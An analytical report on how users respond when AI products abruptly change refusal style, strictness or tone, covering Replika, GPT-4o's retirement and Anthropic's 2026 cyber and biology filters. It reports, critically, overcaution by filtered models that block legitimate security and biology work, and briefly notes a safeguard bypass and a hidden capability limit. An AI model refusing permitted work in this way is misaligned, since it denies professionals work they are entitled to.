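Earlier research suggests two opposite predictions for a sudden change in refusal style. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that people react more strongly when a chatbot violates their expectations than when it meets them, so a sudden change might have a worse effect than the new style alone. Nahar and colleagues cite evidence that a history of success makes users more tolerant of later errors, which could lessen that effect.

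### An experiment on abrupt change

A direct test could use the pharmacy assistant that sends questions about doses to a pharmacist, since its refusals follow a policy. Participants would take a daily quiz about common medicines for ten days and earn a small payment for each correct answer. Of the 18 questions each day, the assistant would answer 13 correctly, answer three wrongly and refuse two. Only the wording of the refusals would differ between participants. The wrong answers would concern harmless details, such as the year a brand was launched, and the researchers would correct them at the end.

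| Group | Days 1 to 5 | Days 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always explained | Explained refusals | Explained refusals |
| Always short | Short refusals | Short refusals |
| Unannounced change | Explained refusals | Short refusals |
| Announced change | Explained refusals | Short refusals, after a notice on day 6 |

The most informative comparison is between the "always short" and "unannounced change" groups on days 6 to 10. Both groups receive the same replies on those days, so any difference must come from what they experienced before. If the group that went through the change trusts the assistant less, the change itself lowered trust. If both groups trust it equally, only the new style matters. Comparing the changed group with its own earlier ratings would not be enough, because people may also grow bored or learn more about medicines over ten days. The announced group would show whether a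 notice helps.

One remaining difference is that, by day 6, the "always short" group has had five days to get used to short refusals. The researchers could add a fifth group that starts on day 6 and sees only short refusals. Its members would be new to short refusals but would not have experienced a change.

To measure trust, the researchers would ask participants to answer each question before seeing the assistant's reply, then let them change their answer. They would record how often people switched to the assistant's answer, separately for correct and wrong ones. They could also let people give up part of their payment to check a reliable leaflet. Participants would rate their satisfaction and trust in separate questions. The researchers would ask whether anyone had noticed a change only at the end, since asking earlier would draw attention to it.

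An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups requires about 175 people per group, and a difference of 0.2 requires about 390. The researchers should recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, and compare the groups' dropout rates, since leaving may be a reaction to the change.

A second experiment would keep the wording constant and raise the number of refusals from two to six a day. The two experiments would be separate because a company that makes its model stricter and rewrites its refusals on the same day can't tell which change upset its users. Companies could also run a more realistic test by switching real accounts to the new style on randomly chosen dates and checking whether people keep using the product, which outsiders cannot observe.

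## What happened when a product's tone or strictness changed suddenly

In the experiments on refusals, no participant saw an assistant change partway through. Users of real products have seen this happen, and some have described it publicly. A sudden change can reduce users' trust in a company because the new rule is stricter, the new tone is colder, nobody warned them, or they can't keep the old version or appeal. Real changes usually combine several of these, so outsiders can't tell from a protest alone what people minded most.

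### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

Replika is an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Harvard Business School, reports that roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Subscribers could also engage in erotic roleplay.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay in every country, without telling users. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know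 why, or how long it would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, which 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023.

| | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
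| Share of posts with a negative tone | 25% | 38% |
| Share mentioning a refund | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |

Negative posts did not become more common over the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise. The mental health figures are weaker evidence because they are based on a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" and amount to four posts before the change and 63 after it.

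The researchers attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion was no longer the same one after the update. They read 100 of the posts their software had labelled sad. In 60, the writer connected the sadness to a change in the companion, and in 40 to losing it altogether.

To test this explanation, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was the same as before, while others read that it had become cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half the scenarios also included an option to return to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, on a scale up to 100.

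| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion colder | 51 | 39 |

People reacted strongly to coldness even though the scenario included no new rule. The option to go back reduced that reaction, but most of it remained. The option also made people slightly more uneasy when nothing had changed, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. These numbers may not apply to an assistant that merely stops saying "I'm sorry", because people were reacting to an imagined event and a companion's rejection of its user goes beyond a cooler tone.

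An update can cause the same trouble even when the company considers it an improvement. In a further experiment with 302 users, imagining a companion with better language skills raised the mourning score from 14 to 21. Imagining one that could talk to thousands more people, and be in love with 600 of them, raised it to 40. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

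GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the main source for the dates here.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default and removes GPT-4o for most users |
| Within days | After protests, OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as an option |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will route some sensitive chats to a reasoning model, whichever model the user picked |
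| 27 September 2025 | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirms that the system may switch models in mid-conversation |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it |

The removal of GPT-4o in August changed the model but not the usage policy. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described reliance on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user said that losing a creative partner "without prior notice" was a huge blow to business. Another complained, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

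Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice framed demands as rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% invoked rights.

In the abstract, Lai calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language occurred together, as Lai acknowledges elsewhere. Some overlap is to be expected, because a person who complains about a lost choice is likely to mention a right to choose. The 1,482 posts also came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could have produced much of the pattern in a group of 31.

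Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Just under half of the posts that were clear enough to classify made a specific demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its changes and answer for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by routing | 21% |
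| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |

Demands for accountability were slightly more common than demands to bring the model back, which suggests that part of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. This ranking is provisional because the posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute. Wu has compared its labels with a human reader's for the reasons people gave, but not yet for their demands.

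The September routing came closest to a stricter rule. A user could select GPT-4o, write about something painful and get an answer from a different model. OpenAI had a safety argument for being less accommodating, since it had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If the warmth was part of the risk, one would expect the most attached users to protest whether the change was a successful safety measure or a bad product decision, so counting posts cannot show which it was.

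OpenAI's manner made the situation worse. At the launch of GPT-5, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and in November an employee who posts as Roon wrote that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon".

OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February. It explained that it had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since added tone controls to newer models, and promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying users and the percentage may be based on all users.

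Many protesters described the newer models as "cold", "robotic" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes that they became less empathetic. If that is right, users may have been reacting to a different style, to more cautious handling of risky subjects or to losing the older model. Later researchers will struggle to settle the question because, as Wu notes, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o available to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI withdrew the updated version, which matched the ChatGPT model more closely, on 17 February 2026.

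### Stricter safeguards on professional work in 2026

The people hurt by the changes in 2026 were often security specialists and biologists trying to do their work. Anthropic introduced stricter cybersecurity filters that spring and broader ones in the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with new cybersecurity filters and a Cyber Verification Program |
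| 9 June | It launches Fable 5, which passes flagged security requests and most biology requests to Opus 4.8 |
| 10 June | It apologises for a hidden limit on AI development requests and agrees to make it visible |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity filter |
| 6 August | Anthropic narrows the biology filter |
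| 6 October | It expands the Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access |

In April, the security practitioner Helton (2026) described asking Claude's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in some new Git settings, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Instead, he received an error message stating that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The message gave cybersecurity as the reason and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment.

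Others had similar trouble. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 reports on the coding site GitHub that month, including reports of blocks on security teaching material and computational biology. Thirty complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem was. For biology, however, independent tests also found more refusals, which rose sharply between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on RefusalBench's protein-design questions.

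Anthropic warned users in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Fable 5's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. It put the share of affected sessions below 5%, but that is an average over all users, and a biologist could expect a far higher rate.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the stricter filter in July followed government controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. The government imposed them after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by its own account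 the extra false flags came from guarding against a minor threat. The company had an interest in playing down the flaw, though government researchers also judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

The filters also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An evaluator who missed that entry could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

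### Verification programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by offering looser filters to people who could prove their work was legitimate. Anthropic's current rules, in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, still let anyone use the general models to review code for security, fix known problems or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware, but security professionals can apply for verification. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* limits the verification programme to paying customers.

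An approved exemption does not remove every block. In an approval notice from September, Anthropic (2026) told a customer that building ransomware and stealing data on a large scale were still prohibited, and that legitimate work might still be blocked. The approval applied to one organisation's account number, so it would not cover an employee signed in to a different account. Some of the complaints in April came from customers whose approved exemptions did not work through the API.

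Biologists waited longer than security workers, who had a programme from the day Opus 4.7's filters arrived. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* shows that in August the company was only beginning to enrol life scientists in a scheme for its strongest models. Others were limited to Opus. Anthropic also charges for some blocked biology requests even when the filter stops them before any answer appears, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. An honest researcher may therefore pay for a request the filter blocked by mistake.

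OpenAI went through a similar sequence in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. When requests looked like risky security work, the company redirected them to the older GPT-5.2. Users complained of false alarms in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, and OpenAI said it planned to add notices. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the notices as appearing first in a test version of its command-line tool. Users could regain access through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Wider access gives the tools to more defenders but requires checking more applicants.

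### Which causes the evidence can separate

| Change | Stricter rule | Colder tone | No warning | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for seven weeks |
| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | No | Users said so | Yes | Yes, for days |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | No | Users said so | No, 15 days' notice | Yes |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Yes | No | Only in a technical document | Yes |
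| Fable 5's open filters, June 2026 | Yes | No | No, explained at launch | Partly, through verification |

The effects of tone and choice are the easiest to separate because De Freitas and colleagues varied them independently. Their experiment shows that a colder tone can hurt users even when no rule has changed, and that being able to go back helps. Lai's results also suggest that losing choice matters for a particular kind of protest, but they can't establish that it caused the protest.

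Nobody has isolated the effect of warning users in advance. The two GPT-4o removals offer a rough comparison, since OpenAI gave no notice of the first and 15 days' notice of the second. Wu found that posting peaked around the second, so notice evidently did not prevent a protest. It may still have made the removal easier for people who never posted. The comparison is also unfair because by February the protesters had a hashtag and six months of practice, and they knew that OpenAI had given way before.

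Fable 5's launch also lets us compare strictness with secrecy. The open filters affected up to 5% of sessions, while Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit on AI development requests affected about 0.03% of traffic. Yet Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the hidden limit caused a backlash within hours and an apology the next day. The researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access in an "under the table fashion". Secrecy was clearly a large part of what angered people, but not all of it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, and making the limit visible doesn't address that objection.

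The effect of a stricter rule by itself is still unknown. Fable 5's open filters come closest to isolating it, but they arrived with a new model. The filters limited what biologists could do with that model, but they could still use Opus 4.8 as before. People may react differently when a product they already depend on becomes stricter.

These studies measured grief, anger and demands, mostly from people who chose to post, and none measured trust itself. The people who posted under #keep4o are a small and unusual group. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study wrote almost ten posts each. If even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users still chose GPT-4o, that would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users, so most of them probably never used the hashtag. Their silence is hard to interpret, because some may not have cared, while others may have left for a competitor or felt too embarrassed to describe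 an attachment to a chatbot. A large protest proves that some users care a great deal, but a company should not treat it as a survey of all its users.

### The case for tightening without warning

Announcing a new filter a month in advance would give attackers that time to exploit the old one. If someone is already using a model to break into a hospital's computers, the company should stop them before explaining the change. Anthropic has said it will begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), such as one in active use against power grids or banks.

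Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned copying the model's abilities. That may mean the strict filters worked, or that few criminals had tried the newest models yet. The report is stronger evidence for acting quickly against known attackers than for broadly filtering everyone's biology questions.

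Tightening can also protect the users themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. Waiting a month for the sake of users who enjoyed the flattery would have been unreasonable. Similarly, a company whose app exposes children to sexual content should remove that content without waiting to draft an announcement.

Companies sometimes use urgency to justify more than it should. Luka had reason to act quickly on minors and on Italy, but it removed a paid feature from adults everywhere. Its best defence would be that it could not reliably tell which users were adults, much as Anthropic could not tell which were foreign nationals. Both cases suggest that companies should set up verification before an emergency, so that they can restrict access without cutting off users they have already verified. However urgent the change, it takes only a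 few minutes to tell users that it was deliberate and when the company will review it.

### What a company can do

Letting people keep or return to the old version has the best evidence behind it, although the option removed only part of the imagined grief. The nearest equivalent for developers is a fixed model version. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations older models for a limited transition period. Ordinary subscribers didn't get a comparable period after February or a copy of the late GPT-4o they knew. A fixed version guarantees little if the company can change the filters or routing around it. A company also can't offer a way back to behaviour it withdrew because it was dangerous.

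Laboratory research gives some support for specific refusal messages because explanations made rare refusals less unsatisfying, though the researchers did not find that the explanations raised trust. A good message would identify the filter, say that the filter may be wrong, and explain what the user can do next. The error message Helton received did most of this but also suggested that he had broken the rules. When OpenAI suspends access over suspected security misuse, it returns the code "cyber_policy" to the software, so developers can distinguish the suspension from an ordinary fault.

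The evidence for advance notice is mostly practical, since a business that relies on a model needs time to test a replacement. Notice probably helps less with people's attachment to the old model, as what happened in February 2026 suggests. When a change isn't urgent, a company could reasonably give a month's notice, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their usage policies.

No study has tested whether a dated changelog preserves trust. Wu's figures show that protesters wanted explanations, but not that explanations would have preserved their trust. Still, a changelog takes little effort and lets outsiders check what happened. After the dispute over the hidden limit, Anthropic added a changelog to Fable 5's technical document that records the switch to a visible fallback. An equally useful entry for ChatGPT would give the date routing began and the kinds of conversation it affected.

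There is the least evidence on whether appeals work, even though verification was the main remedy companies offered in 2026. Having a form doesn't show that the process works, especially when approved customers still get blocked and users on free plans can't apply. A company could provide evidence by publishing how long applicants wait and how often its staff overturn a block.
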